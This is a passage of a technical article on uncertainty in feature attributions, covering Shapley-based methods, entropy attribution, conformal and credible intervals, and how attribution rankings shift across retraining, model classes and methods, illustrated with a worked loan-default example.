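# Uncertainty in Explanations: Attributing Predictive Entropy and Putting Intervals Around Feature Attributions

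## Two questions: what makes a prediction uncertain, and how sure is its explanation

Feature attribution methods explain what a machine-learning model does with a single input. They give each input feature a score that measures how much it contributed to whichever output the user wants to explain. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) observe in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* that practitioners apply such methods to models in law, medicine and finance.

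A lender's model puts the probability of default at 0.6 for an applicant with a low income and a missed payment on file. An ordinary attribution assigns each of these two features a share of the difference between 0.6 and the average applicant's probability. Because 0.6 is close to even odds, a loan officer may instead want to know which features make the prediction so uncertain. The officer may also doubt the explanation and ask whether the attribution scores would change if the software computed them again, or if the lender retrained the model on another year of loans.

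A feature's score for a prediction does not measure how much that feature contributes to the prediction's uncertainty. Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023) give a simple example in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*. Two features, X and Z, each vary uniformly between 0 and 1, and the outcome follows a normal distribution with mean X and standard deviation Z. The best prediction is X, so ordinary scores give X all the credit and Z none, even though Z alone determines how widely the outcomes scatter around the prediction.

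The source of the uncertainty also affects what to do next. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (Koenen, Battistin and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner with an uncertain forecast. The planner has to hedge if the uncertainty comes from a volatile input, but more data might reduce it if it comes from thin historical data. An officer who doubts the scores themselves has to find out what could vary between one computation and the next.

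### The Shapley value

Many attribution methods rest on the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members. In a model, the features take the place of the members. The user first needs a value function, a rule v that gives each subset S of features a worth. Usually the worth is the model's expected output when one knows only the features in S. With d features in all, forming the set N, the score of feature j is

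φ_j = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{j}} [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Feature j's attribution is the average change in v when j is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the features one at a time.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, named scores of this kind SHAP and showed that they are the only additive scores that meet three conditions. The scores and a base value must add up to the output, an absent feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall when the model changes in a way that raises that feature's contribution or leaves it unchanged. The theorem holds for a given v but doesn't determine which v to use, and most of the problems come from that choice.

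In the loan example, suppose that 40 per cent of applicants have both a low income and a missed payment, 40 per cent have neither, 10 per cent have only the low income and 10 per cent have only the missed payment. The model predicts a default probability of 0.1 with neither, 0.2 with a low income alone, 0.3 with a missed payment alone and 0.6 with both. The average over all applicants is 0.33, which is the expected prediction when neither feature is known.

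To calculate the worth of knowing only the income, we have to fill in the unknown payment record. Marginal sampling draws it from all applicants, whatever their income. Half of them have a missed payment, so the worth is ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.40. By the same method, the worth of knowing only the payment record is 0.45. Income therefore adds 0.07 when it comes first (0.40 − 0.33) and 0.15 when it comes second (0.60 − 0.45), which averages to 0.11. The missed payment adds 0.12 when it comes first and 0.20 when it comes second, which averages to 0.16. The two averages add up to 0.27, the full difference between 0.33 and 0.60.

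Conditional sampling draws the unknown feature only from applicants who match this applicant on the known features. Among low-income applicants, 80 per cent have a missed payment, so the worth of knowing the income rises to 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.52.

| | Marginal sampling | Conditional sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Worth of knowing nothing | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Worth of knowing the low income | 0.40 | 0.52 |
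| Worth of knowing the missed payment | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Worth of knowing both | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Score of the low income | 0.11 | 0.125 |
| Score of the missed payment | 0.16 | 0.145 |

The model and the applicant are the same in both columns, and the gap between the two scores has shrunk from 0.05 to 0.02. The two value functions agree only when the features are independent of one another, as Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out. (Much of the literature writes "interventional" for marginal and "observational" for conditional.)

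Dependence between features can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model of five-year mortality on health-survey data from 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but leaving out body mass index. Body mass index received no credit under marginal sampling, but it received some under conditional sampling because it carries information about the features that the model uses.

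Whether that share is a mistake depends on what the explanation is for. Chen and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, ranked each applicant's features by score, and reset up to ten of them to the population mean in that order. The predicted odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's marginal score equals the change that resetting it produces. But it does show that marginal scores suit an applicant who wants to know what would change the model's prediction. In a second experiment, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them, and fitted a sparse linear model. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes, because the sparse model had picked some genes out of correlated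 groups and dropped the rest.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a drawback of each way of filling in features. Conditional sampling needs an additional model of how the features relate, and marginal sampling queries the predictor at points unlike its training data, such as a 22-year-old with thirty years of employment. Software does not always show which method it uses. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional expectation and then approximated it by assuming that the features are independent, which amounts to marginal sampling.

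### Estimating the scores by regression

Twenty features have 1,048,576 subsets, so exact calculation soon becomes impractical. Two common methods estimate the scores from a limited number of model queries by fitting a linear regression.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME first represents the case as a list of components that can be present or absent, such as the words of a text or patches of an image. It then switches off random selections of components, runs the model on each altered input, and weights each result more heavily the closer the altered input is to the original. It fits a linear model with few terms to these weighted results and uses the coefficients as the components' scores. The linear model only has to match the original model near the case being explained. In the paper's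 example, a model predicts that a patient has flu; sneezing and headache receive positive scores, and the absence of fatigue receives a negative one.

KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, keeps the regression and changes the weights. An altered input with k of the d features present gets the weight

(d − 1) / [ C(d, k) × k × (d − k) ]

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of d. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or d, which forces the fit to pass exactly through the base value and the actual prediction. With these weights, and with every subset included, the regression returns the Shapley values. The loan case confirms it. The fit must start at 0.33 and end at 0.60, and it should come as near as possible to 0.40 for income alone and 0.45 for the missed payment alone. Since the two single-feature subsets carry equal weight, the least-squares solution misses both by the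 same 0.04, which gives scores of 0.11 and 0.16 again.

When there are many features, the regression uses a random sample of altered inputs, called perturbations, so the scores depend on the sample. Slack and colleagues show that, for a single case from the criminal-justice dataset COMPAS, LIME gave contradictory scores for the same prediction when run with 100 perturbations and with 2,000. Using more perturbations reduces this kind of variation, and enumerating all the subsets removes it from KernelSHAP. Neither affects the variation that comes from retraining, because a retrained model is a different function with its own Shapley values.

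### Entropy and its two parts

To attribute uncertainty one needs a number for it, and the usual choice is entropy. If a model gives outcome y the probability p(y), the entropy of its prediction is

H = −Σ_y p(y) log p(y)

in bits when the logarithm has base 2 and in nats when it is natural. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, or 0.693 nats. A coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has 0.08 bits, since the result is nearly certain in advance. The applicant at 0.6 has 0.97 bits, almost the maximum for a yes-or-no outcome, while an applicant at 0.1 has 0.47. Watson and colleagues put entropy in place of the prediction in the value function, so that the Shapley formula divides bits of uncertainty among the features.

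A prediction can have high entropy for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty is uncertainty about the outcome that would remain even if we knew the right model. For example, some borrowers with identical files repay and others do not. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right model, and more training data can in principle reduce it.

The standard way to separate them uses an ensemble, a set of M models for the same task. The members may be the trees of a random forest or several neural networks trained from different random starting points. Neural networks are expensive to train, and Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, put the usual number at five to ten. If member m predicts the distribution p_m, then

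total = H( (1/M) Σ_m p_m )

aleatoric = (1/M) Σ_m H( p_m )

epistemic = total − aleatoric

The total uncertainty is the entropy of the members' average prediction. The aleatoric part is the average of the members' own entropies, which is the uncertainty that would remain on average if we knew which member was right. The epistemic part is the difference between the two. It is never negative and equals zero when all members predict the same distribution.

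Suppose one member of a two-member ensemble gives an applicant a 0.9 probability of default and the other gives 0.1. The average is 0.5, so the total entropy is 1 bit. Each member's prediction has an entropy of 0.469 bits, so the aleatoric part is 0.469 bits and the epistemic part is the remaining 0.531. If both members give a second applicant a probability of 0.5, the total is again 1 bit, but all of it is aleatoric. A lender who looks only at the average prediction cannot tell these applicants apart. Yet more data on similar borrowers might reduce the uncertainty about the first applicant, while the ensemble's predictions give no reason to expect this for the second.

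Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either, depending on the class of models and the set of features. For example, the effect of job security on repayment looks like chance if the lender does not record it, but a model can learn part of that effect once the lender adds job security to the file. Wimmer and colleagues go further and dispute that the entropy formulas properly measure the two kinds of uncertainty.

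### Calibration, credible intervals and conformal intervals

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. In an example from *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020), among all cases with a predicted probability of about 0.80, the event should happen about 80 per cent of the time. A common summary is the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of predictions grouped by confidence. Calibration describes a population of cases, so a model that gives every applicant the overall default rate is perfectly calibrated, even though it cannot distinguish one applicant from another.

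A credible interval is a range that contains an unknown quantity with a stated probability under a Bayesian posterior, the distribution obtained by combining a prior belief with data through an assumed model. If 6 of 10 comparable borrowers defaulted, and the lender initially considered every default rate equally likely, the 95 per cent credible interval for the rate runs from about 0.31 to 0.83. The 95 per cent probability depends on the prior and the model. If the borrowers were not in fact comparable, intervals computed this way may contain the true rate more or less often than 95 per cent of the time. Slack and colleagues compute such intervals for attribution scores.

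Split conformal prediction gets its range from ranked errors instead of a posterior. Suppose the lender wants a range for the amount a defaulting borrower will leave unpaid. In the basic version described in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024), the lender fits a model on one part of the data and computes its absolute errors on the rest. The lender then sorts these n errors from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where α is the tolerated error rate. With 99 held-out cases and a 90 per cent coverage target, that is the 90th smallest error. If it equals $2,000, the conformal interval for a new borrower is the prediction plus or minus $2,000.

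The guarantee rests on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the held-out cases and the new one is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it falls among the lowest 90 at least 90 per cent of the time. This holds even for a bad model, though its intervals will be wide. The coverage is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over new cases and over the draw of the held-out data. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) contrasts this with the stronger requirement that coverage hold for each kind of case. For example, if four fifths of borrowers are salaried and the rest are self-employed, intervals that cover 95 per cent of the salaried and only 70 per cent of the self-employed still reach 90 per cent overall.

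### The order of decisions

These tools are for different questions, so the order of choices matters, and the first choice is which output to explain. For the loan applicant, it could be the probability of default, the entropy of the prediction, or only the epistemic part of that entropy, and a feature may rank high for one and low for another. This choice includes the value function. A lender who must give an applicant reasons has grounds to use marginal sampling, while an economist studying what is associated with default has grounds to prefer conditional sampling.

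The next step is to decide which source of variation matters. An auditor who wants to know whether two runs of the explanation software would agree should hold the model and the applicant fixed and vary the perturbations. A regulator who asks whether the lender's stated reasons would survive an update has to consider retraining on new data. Someone worried about typing errors in the file should vary the input. An interval that accounts for only one of these sources can be very narrow even when another source changes the scores a great deal, and the interval alone won't reveal this.

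It makes sense to pick a method only after that. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They trace many such disagreements to the methods' built-in assumptions about what an absent feature means and what to compare the case with. A user who starts by choosing software accepts one set of these assumptions, usually without seeing it.

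## Measuring and bounding how far an attribution moves

A lender who reruns the whole pipeline and gets new attribution scores can't tell whether the explainer's random sample, a corrected file or the retrained model caused the change. The lender can find out by changing only one of these at a time.

| Source | What to change | What to hold fixed | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer's random sample | The explainer's seed | Model, case, settings | Standard deviation of each score |
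| Input | The case, by small realistic amounts | Model, background rows, explainer's seed | Local Lipschitz ratio, largest change in each score |
| Training seed | The seed used in training | Training rows, settings, case, explainer | Standard deviation, swap rate of pairs that matter |
| Training data | The training rows | Training seed, settings, case, explainer | Standard deviation, swap rate of pairs that matter |
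| Model class | For example, trees to logistic regression | Training rows, case, explainer, output scale | Rank correlation, top-k overlap |
| Attribution method | For example, SHAP to LIME | Model, case | Top-k overlap, rank correlation |

Marginal sampling fills in the unknown features with values from a set of records called background rows. Replacing these rows changes the worth of the feature subsets even if the model stays the same, so the rows should stay fixed unless the explainer's own sampling is being studied.

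The standard deviation of a score is the easiest of these numbers to use because it is in the units of the output. If the low income has a score of 0.11 and the missed payment 0.16, each with a standard deviation of 0.002 over 30 runs, sampling noise will not reverse their order. Scores from different methods often have different units, in which case only the order of the features can be compared.

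Spearman's rank correlation compares two complete rankings, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. It counts a swap between two negligible features as heavily as a swap at the top. It is also coarse when there are few features, and with three it can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scoring features that two explanations have in common. Two unrelated rankings of d features overlap by k/d on average, so an overlap of 0.25 between the top quarters is no more than chance would produce.

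The swap rate (or flip rate) of two features can mean either the share of runs that rank them in the less common order or the share of pairs of runs that order them differently. If 5 of 50 runs rank income first, the rate is 10 per cent by the first definition and 18 per cent by the second, so anyone reporting a swap rate has to state which definition they used.

### Running the same explainer again

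LIME fits its linear model to a new random sample of altered inputs each time it runs. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, described three sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations: the random draw, the settings (chiefly how far from the case LIME samples), and differences between cases in how sensible the explanation looks. They generated data with eight features and used a known decision tree to divide the cases into six regions, each with three features that determined the label. They trained a random forest on the data, ran LIME 100 times on one point from each region, and recorded the top three features each time.

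The selected features varied from run to run. A worse problem was that LIME often favoured the features that divided the data into regions over those that determined the label within the region. When Zhang and colleagues cut the sampling width to a tenth for one point, LIME selected the three correct features. A small standard deviation across runs would not have ruled out this error, because an explainer can return the wrong features consistently.

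They also trained a random forest to imitate the COMPAS risk scores and ran LIME 50 times on each of two defendants. LIME selected the same features nearly every time, including race and age, and they judged these explanations trustworthy. That conclusion was too strong, because repeated runs at one setting do not show whether the explanations would change at another, such as a different number of perturbations, which Slack and colleagues varied.

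Sampling noise can be small compared with the effect of retraining. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, measured both on the Wisconsin breast cancer data, which have 30 features and so 435 pairs. They ranked features by global importance, the average absolute Shapley value over many cases, and called a pair unstable if its swap rate exceeded 10 per cent. They ran KernelSHAP 20 times on a single neural network, with 50 new background rows each time, and found 47 unstable pairs (11 per cent). With 200 rows, this fell to 18 (4 per cent). Across 20 networks trained from different starting points, 380 pairs (87 per cent) were unstable. Two measurements of tumour size, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", never changed places on the single network but had a swap rate of 40 per cent across the 20 networks.

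### Retraining the same kind of model

Caraker and colleagues ran their main experiments with XGBoost, a library for gradient-boosted trees, in which each small decision tree is added to correct the errors of those before it. They trained 50 models on the breast cancer data and computed exact Shapley values with TreeSHAP, an algorithm for tree models. When the seed determined both the split into training and test data and which 80 per cent of the training rows each tree used, 162 of the 435 pairs (37 per cent) were unstable. When they fixed the split and let the seed determine only the rows, 102 pairs (23 per cent) were unstable.

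They attribute about 63 per cent of the instability to the models and the rest to the changing test set. The experiment does not support that division, because the first version changed the training rows as well as the test rows. Separating their effects would take another run with new training rows and a fixed test set. The 23 per cent figure is the cleaner measure of the training seed's effect.

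In a separate experiment, they fixed the seed and trained 50 models on different 80 per cent samples of the rows, which gave 45 unstable pairs. Varying only XGBoost's internal subsampling gave 67. They describe the effect of changing the rows as comparable to or greater than that of internal subsampling, although by this count it was smaller. In both cases some pairs had swap rates close to one half.

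XGBoost is deterministic when row and column subsampling are turned off. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models this way, each with a different seed, and got identical rankings. Anyone who finds no variation across seeds should therefore first check whether the models' predictions differ.

To see how common unstable pairs are, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets. In 52 of the datasets (68 per cent), at least one pair of correlated features had a swap rate above 10 per cent. One such pair is enough to count a dataset as unstable, so the share rises sharply with the number of features, from 35 per cent of datasets with fewer than 20 features to 93 per cent of those with 20 to 99. For the same reason, the 68 per cent is not the share of explanations that are unreliable. In data on 32,581 Lending Club loans, they found three groups of correlated features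 but no unstable pair, because in each group one feature clearly mattered more than the other.

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, separately varied several sources of randomness in neural network training. (The "Rashomon effect" is the existence of many different models that perform about equally well.) For each of three tabular and two image datasets, they trained pools of 100 networks. The networks differed only in their initial weights in one pool, only in the order of the training data in another, and only in the pattern of dropout, which switches off random units during training, in a third. In a fourth pool all three varied. From each pool they kept the models whose accuracy was within a set tolerance of the best, from 0.1 to 3 percentage points. When two models predicted the same class for a case, they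 compared the models' explanations under four attribution methods by measuring the overlap of the top 5 to 25 per cent of features.

On the tabular data, explanations generally overlapped least when the initial weights differed, and the pool in which everything varied gave similar results. Data order and dropout changed the explanations less, so a lender who fixes the data order but not the initial weights has probably left the larger source of variation uncontrolled. The differences were smaller on images, but the type of data may not be the reason, because the image networks also had a different architecture. The top 10 per cent of two unrelated rankings overlap by 10 per cent on average, however many values are ranked. This counts against Apicella and colleagues' suggestion that chance agreement is more likely on images because the top 10 per cent then covers some 307 values.

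The number of near-equivalent models poorly predicted how much their explanations differed. On the tabular data, varying the initial weights usually left the fewest models within the tolerance, but those models' explanations agreed least.

### Changing the model class or the attribution method

Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four kinds of tree ensemble and a logistic regression on 24 datasets with three seeds each. He compared their Shapley values only on the test cases where all five models predicted the same class, about 68 per cent of the total. Of 93,510 comparisons, 35.4 per cent had a rank correlation below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.676 between two tree models and 0.415 between a tree model and the logistic regression.

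The disagreement extended to the top-ranked features, which people read first. On census data, the top features for XGBoost's income predictions were mostly marital status, relationship and occupation, while those for the logistic regression were education, sex and age. At least one of the top three features differed for 199 of 200 people for whom the two models made the same prediction. Someone using these attributions to audit for sex discrimination might flag the logistic regression and pass XGBoost.

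Thackshanaramana concludes that model class drives the disagreement and that training randomness explains none of it. His main evidence is a test on identical data splits, in which XGBoost models with different seeds had a rank correlation of exactly 1.000 with each other and only 0.369 with logistic regression. The perfect agreement is probably an artefact, because he used XGBoost's default settings, under which there is no subsampling and the seed has no effect, so he was most likely comparing identical models. Neural networks had an average correlation of 0.552 with each other, hardly more than the 0.509 between neural networks and trees.

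Two other features of the design limit what we can conclude from the 35.4 per cent rate. Models "agreed" if they predicted the same class, so a default probability of 0.55 counted as agreeing with one of 0.95. The rate also varied by dataset, at 61.4 per cent on a text dataset with 856 word features and 12.3 per cent on a banknote dataset with four features. Thackshanaramana explains this difference by interactions between features, but the arbitrary order of hundreds of near-zero scores would also lower the rank correlation. The top-three comparison avoids that problem, so it is the stronger evidence that a change of class matters.

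The choice of attribution method can also change which model looks stable. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three image networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes. They used two related methods, LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, to draw heat maps at epoch 8, when only the final layers had been trained, and at epoch 19, after fine-tuning. They compared the maps from the two epochs on 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both times. Their main measure was overlap, the area highlighted at both epochs divided by the area highlighted at either, and they also computed the correlation between the maps.

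| Network | LayerCAM: overlap | LayerCAM: correlation | Grad-CAM++: overlap | Grad-CAM++: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.220 | 0.643 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.368 | 0.690 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.403 | 0.383 | 0.506 |

InceptionV3 has the highest overlap when LayerCAM produces the maps, and DenseNet201 has the highest when Grad-CAM++ does. Elangovan and Ting call this a complete reversal, although ResNet50V2 comes last both times. They conclude that nobody should call a model's explanations stable without naming the attribution method. The statistic should probably be named too, because in their results ranking the networks by correlation exactly reverses the overlap order under each method, making ResNet50V2 the most stable with both. The experiment measures change during fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much the maps would differ between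 two complete training runs.

### A bound for small changes in the input

The usual measure of sensitivity to the input is the local Lipschitz ratio:

ratio(x) = max over x′ near x of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

Here φ(x) is the list of scores for case x, and the double bars denote distance. One estimates the ratio by making many small changes to the case, explaining each altered version, and taking the largest value found. The features need a common scale first, because measuring income in dollars instead of thousands of dollars would change the result. The explainer must also reuse the same random sample each time. Otherwise the sampling noise stays the same size as the changes to the case shrink, and the ratio grows without limit. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2018 finding by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola that LIME explanations can be stable for linear models but not always for nonlinear ones.

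A search can miss the worst change, so the estimated ratio may be too low. For marginal Shapley values, a short calculation gives a limit from above. Call an input mixed if it takes some features from the case and the rest from a background row. Suppose that f is L-Lipschitz on all mixed inputs, which means that its output never changes by more than L times the distance between two of them. The worth of a subset S for case x is

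v_x(S) = E[ f(x_S, Z) ]

where Z stands for the remaining features of a random background row. Replacing x by x′ changes each term in this average by at most L‖x − x′‖, so it changes the worth by no more than that:

|v_x(S) − v_x′(S)| ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

In the Shapley formula, both terms of each difference v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) can move by L‖x − x′‖, possibly in opposite directions, and the weights add up to 1. Hence

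|φ_j(x) − φ_j(x′)| ≤ 2L ‖x − x′‖

Suppose the lender's model never changes its predicted probability by more than 0.02 per $1,000 of income on any mixed input. A $500 typing error in income then changes the output by at most 0.01 and each score by at most 0.02. If the scores are 0.11 for income and 0.16 for the missed payment, the gap of 0.05 can shrink by at most 0.04, so the missed payment still scores higher.

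Boosted trees have no finite L because their output jumps wherever a feature crosses a split threshold. Measuring the jump directly still gives a version of the bound. If a change to the case alters the output by at most η on every mixed input, each score moves by at most 2η. The argument fails for conditional sampling because changing a known feature also changes the distribution from which the explainer draws the unknown ones, so the worth can change even where f is flat.

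### A bound for two models, and why accuracy does not supply it

The same steps work for two models, f and g, and one applicant. If their outputs differ by at most ε on every mixed input, each subset's worth differs by at most ε, and each score by at most 2ε. Two features whose scores differ by more than 4ε under f therefore keep their order under g. The factor 2 is hard to improve. Suppose g adds ε to f's prediction for anyone with a missed payment and subtracts ε for everyone else. If 1 per cent of applicants have a missed payment, the missed-payment feature's score for such an applicant is 1.98ε higher under g than under f.

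Nearly equal test accuracy does not guarantee that two models have nearly equal scores, so test results are not enough to set ε. Test accuracy only constrains models where there are data, and marginal Shapley values also depend on their outputs elsewhere. Suppose half of all applicants have both a low income and a missed payment, and the other half have neither. Model A uses only income and predicts 0.6 for a low income and 0.1 otherwise. Model B uses only the payment record and predicts 0.6 for a missed payment and 0.1 otherwise. The two models agree on every applicant, so no test on real applicants can distinguish them.

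| Score for an applicant with both features | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Low income, marginal sampling | 0.25 | 0 |
| Missed payment, marginal sampling | 0 | 0.25 |
| Low income, conditional sampling | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Missed payment, conditional sampling | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The models differ by 0.5 on an applicant with a low income and a clean payment record. No such applicant exists in the data, but marginal sampling creates one when it mixes records. The two-model bound is correct here but useless, since it allows a difference of 1.

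Conditional sampling only evaluates the models on realistic inputs. If two models differ by at most ε on all such inputs, their conditional scores differ by at most 2ε. Equal accuracy isn't enough to guarantee this bound, because two models can be equally accurate on average and still disagree about particular applicants.

### Why entropy scores can move more

For a yes-or-no outcome with predicted probability p, the entropy is H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), and its slope is

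H′(p) = log₂( (1 − p) / p )

Entropy attributions can move most where the model is confident, because entropy is most sensitive to the predicted probability p there. The slope of binary entropy is 0 at p = 0.5 and −6.6 bits per unit of probability at p = 0.99. If a retrained model predicts 0.51 instead of 0.50, the entropy falls by 0.0003 bits. If it predicts 0.98 instead of 0.99, the entropy rises by 0.061 bits, about 200 times as much.

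This matters even for an applicant whose own prediction is near 0.5, because the scores average the entropy over mixed inputs, and the model may be very confident about some of those. If all predictions on mixed inputs lie between 0.01 and 0.99, the input bound holds for entropy with 6.6L in place of L. The slope of the entropy grows without limit as predictions approach 0 or 1, so no such constant exists if predictions can get arbitrarily close to either.

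The two-model bound fares better, because two binary entropies differ by at most H(|p − q|). If the models' probabilities differ by at most ε on all mixed inputs, with ε no greater than 0.5, their entropy scores differ by at most 2H(ε). For ε = 0.01, that limit is 0.16 bits, compared with 0.02 for probability scores. An applicant's probability scores may be steady across retrained models while the entropy scores are not, so a stability check on the probability scores can't replace one on the entropy scores.

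### The collinearity impossibility result

Models A and B are an extreme case of what Caraker and colleagues claim happens in general with collinear (strongly correlated) features. They define three properties of a ranking of features by global importance. A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever j has the higher importance in that model. It is stable if it is the same for all models, and complete if it orders every pair of features. According to their theorem, no ranking has all three properties if, for every pair of features j and k in a correlated group, j is more important in some model and k is more important in another.

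The result follows because a complete ranking must put one of the two features above the other, say j above k. If the ranking is also stable, it puts j above k for every model. But some model gives k the higher importance, so the ranking isn't faithful to that model.

Caraker and colleagues checked this result with a proof assistant, and it is valid. But it nearly restates its premise, since a single ranking can't match two models that order the features differently. Faithfulness and stability conflict even without completeness, because their definition requires a faithful ranking to put j first for one model and k first for the other. Their claim that one can have any two of the three properties holds only under a weaker definition, in which a ranking is faithful as long as it never contradicts a model. That definition allows a tie between j and k.

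The theorem applies only when its premise holds, which Caraker and colleagues establish using symmetry. If swapping two features leaves the joint distribution of features and outcomes unchanged, then swapping their roles inside a model gives another model with the same expected loss and the opposite ranking. The features must be interchangeable, with equal effects on the outcome, so correlation alone is not enough. In the paper's synthetic credit data, income and credit score had a correlation of 0.98 but never swapped ranks, because one clearly mattered more.

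Caraker and colleagues' argument doesn't fully support their further claim that either order is equally likely for any correlated group. Symmetry of the population gives each order a probability of one half when both the dataset and the seed are redrawn. It doesn't guarantee this when only the seed changes, because chance will have made one feature slightly more predictive in that dataset, and that feature may come first under most seeds. The claim also rests on a proposition that two collinear features almost never tie exactly, which they acknowledge they prove only informally.

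The quantitative results are weaker still. For boosted trees, they derive that the dominant feature of a correlated group should receive 1/(1 − ρ²) times the importance of the others, where ρ is the correlation. At ρ = 0.95 this predicts a ratio of about 10, but the ratios they measured in how often the trees split on each feature were between 1.3 and 2.6. They also ran two experiments on how different the effects of two features must be for their order to be stable. At a correlation of 0.9 and a difference in effects of 0.2, the swap rate is 48 per cent in one experiment and zero in the other.

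When two features carry nearly the same information and matter about equally, their order in one model's explanation depends mostly on chance in training. But a swap between them can be a small change. In the breast cancer data, worst perimeter and worst area had a swap rate of 48 per cent, yet their average importances over the 50 models were 0.940 and 0.901. Reports of a swap rate should therefore include the size of the gap in importance.

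Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the importances over at least 25 models and reporting ties where the order remains unclear. For this pair, the swap rate between averages of 25 models was still 30 per cent. It reached zero at 50, but they had only 50 models, so there was no second average to compare with the first. An average also describes a family of models, while an applicant rejected by one of them may want to know about that model. Reporting the two features as a group, with their combined importance, avoids the arbitrary order without needing a precise threshold.

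They also argue that conditional sampling does not solve the problem when the features have equal effects, and they prove that opposite rankings can still occur. But if two models differ by at most ε on all realistic inputs, two features can swap ranks for a given case only if their conditional scores for that case are within 4ε of each other. In models A and B, both features score 0.125. Their supporting experiment used a mode of the SHAP software that they say does not implement conditional attribution exactly.

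### Certificates for the prediction

A stability certificate instead concerns the class that a classifier predicts from only the features an attribution selects, such as the top five. The other features are hidden, for instance by setting them to a neutral value. The selection is hard-stable at radius r if restoring up to r hidden features, in any combination, never changes the predicted class.

Checking this directly soon becomes too expensive. With 20 hidden features and r = 5, there are 21,700 sets to test, but with 200 hidden features there are about 2.6 billion. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, replaced the all-or-nothing requirement with a rate. Soft stability is the share of these sets that leave the predicted class unchanged. The algorithm for estimating it is simple:

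1. Draw N sets uniformly at random from all the ways of restoring up to r hidden features.
2. Run the classifier on the selected features together with each of these sets.
3. Report the share of runs in which the class stays the same.

By Hoeffding's inequality, the reported share lies within ε of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ if

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With ε = δ = 0.05, that means 738 runs, regardless of the classifier or the number of features. If the class stays the same in 720 of them, the estimated rate is 0.976 and, with 95 per cent confidence, the true rate is at least 0.926.

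Most of the sets restore the full r features (71 per cent of them with 20 hidden features and r = 5), so the rate mainly describes additions of that size. A sample with no change of class doesn't establish hard stability. If 738 runs produce no change, up to about 0.4 per cent of the sets could still change the class, at 95 per cent confidence.

An officer can use the certificate to judge whether the listed reasons are enough to keep the decision the same as more of the file comes into view. The certificate does not bound changes in the attribution scores, because the calculation uses the scores only to select features and keeps the model and training seed fixed. A classifier that approves every applicant has a soft stability of 1 for any selection of features, even a random one. To find out whether the same reasons would head the list after retraining, the officer has to retrain the model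 and compare the scores.

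## Why calibration and epistemic uncertainty do not measure explanation instability

Retraining a model dozens of times takes a lot of compute, and a lender often already has the model's calibration error and the disagreement among the members of an ensemble. But a good result on either measure does not mean that the attribution scores are stable, as a few models simple enough to work out by hand show.

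### Identical predictions with different scores

Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, are always equal and take the values 1 and −1 equally often. The logit of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), so a logit of 2 means a probability of 0.88 and a logit of −2 means 0.12. Let the true logit of the outcome be 2x₁. Three models compute the logit as 2x₁, as 2x₂ and as x₁ + x₂.

The three models give the same prediction in every case that can occur. All three are perfectly calibrated, and an ensemble of them has zero epistemic uncertainty on every real case. Their marginal Shapley values still differ. In a linear model, a feature's marginal score on the logit scale is its coefficient times the distance of its value from its mean, which is 0 here. For a case with x₁ = x₂ = 1, the scores are:

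| Model's logit | Predicted probability | Marginal scores (x₁, x₂) | Conditional scores (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ | 0.88 | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 2x₂ | 0.88 | (0, 2) | (1, 1) |
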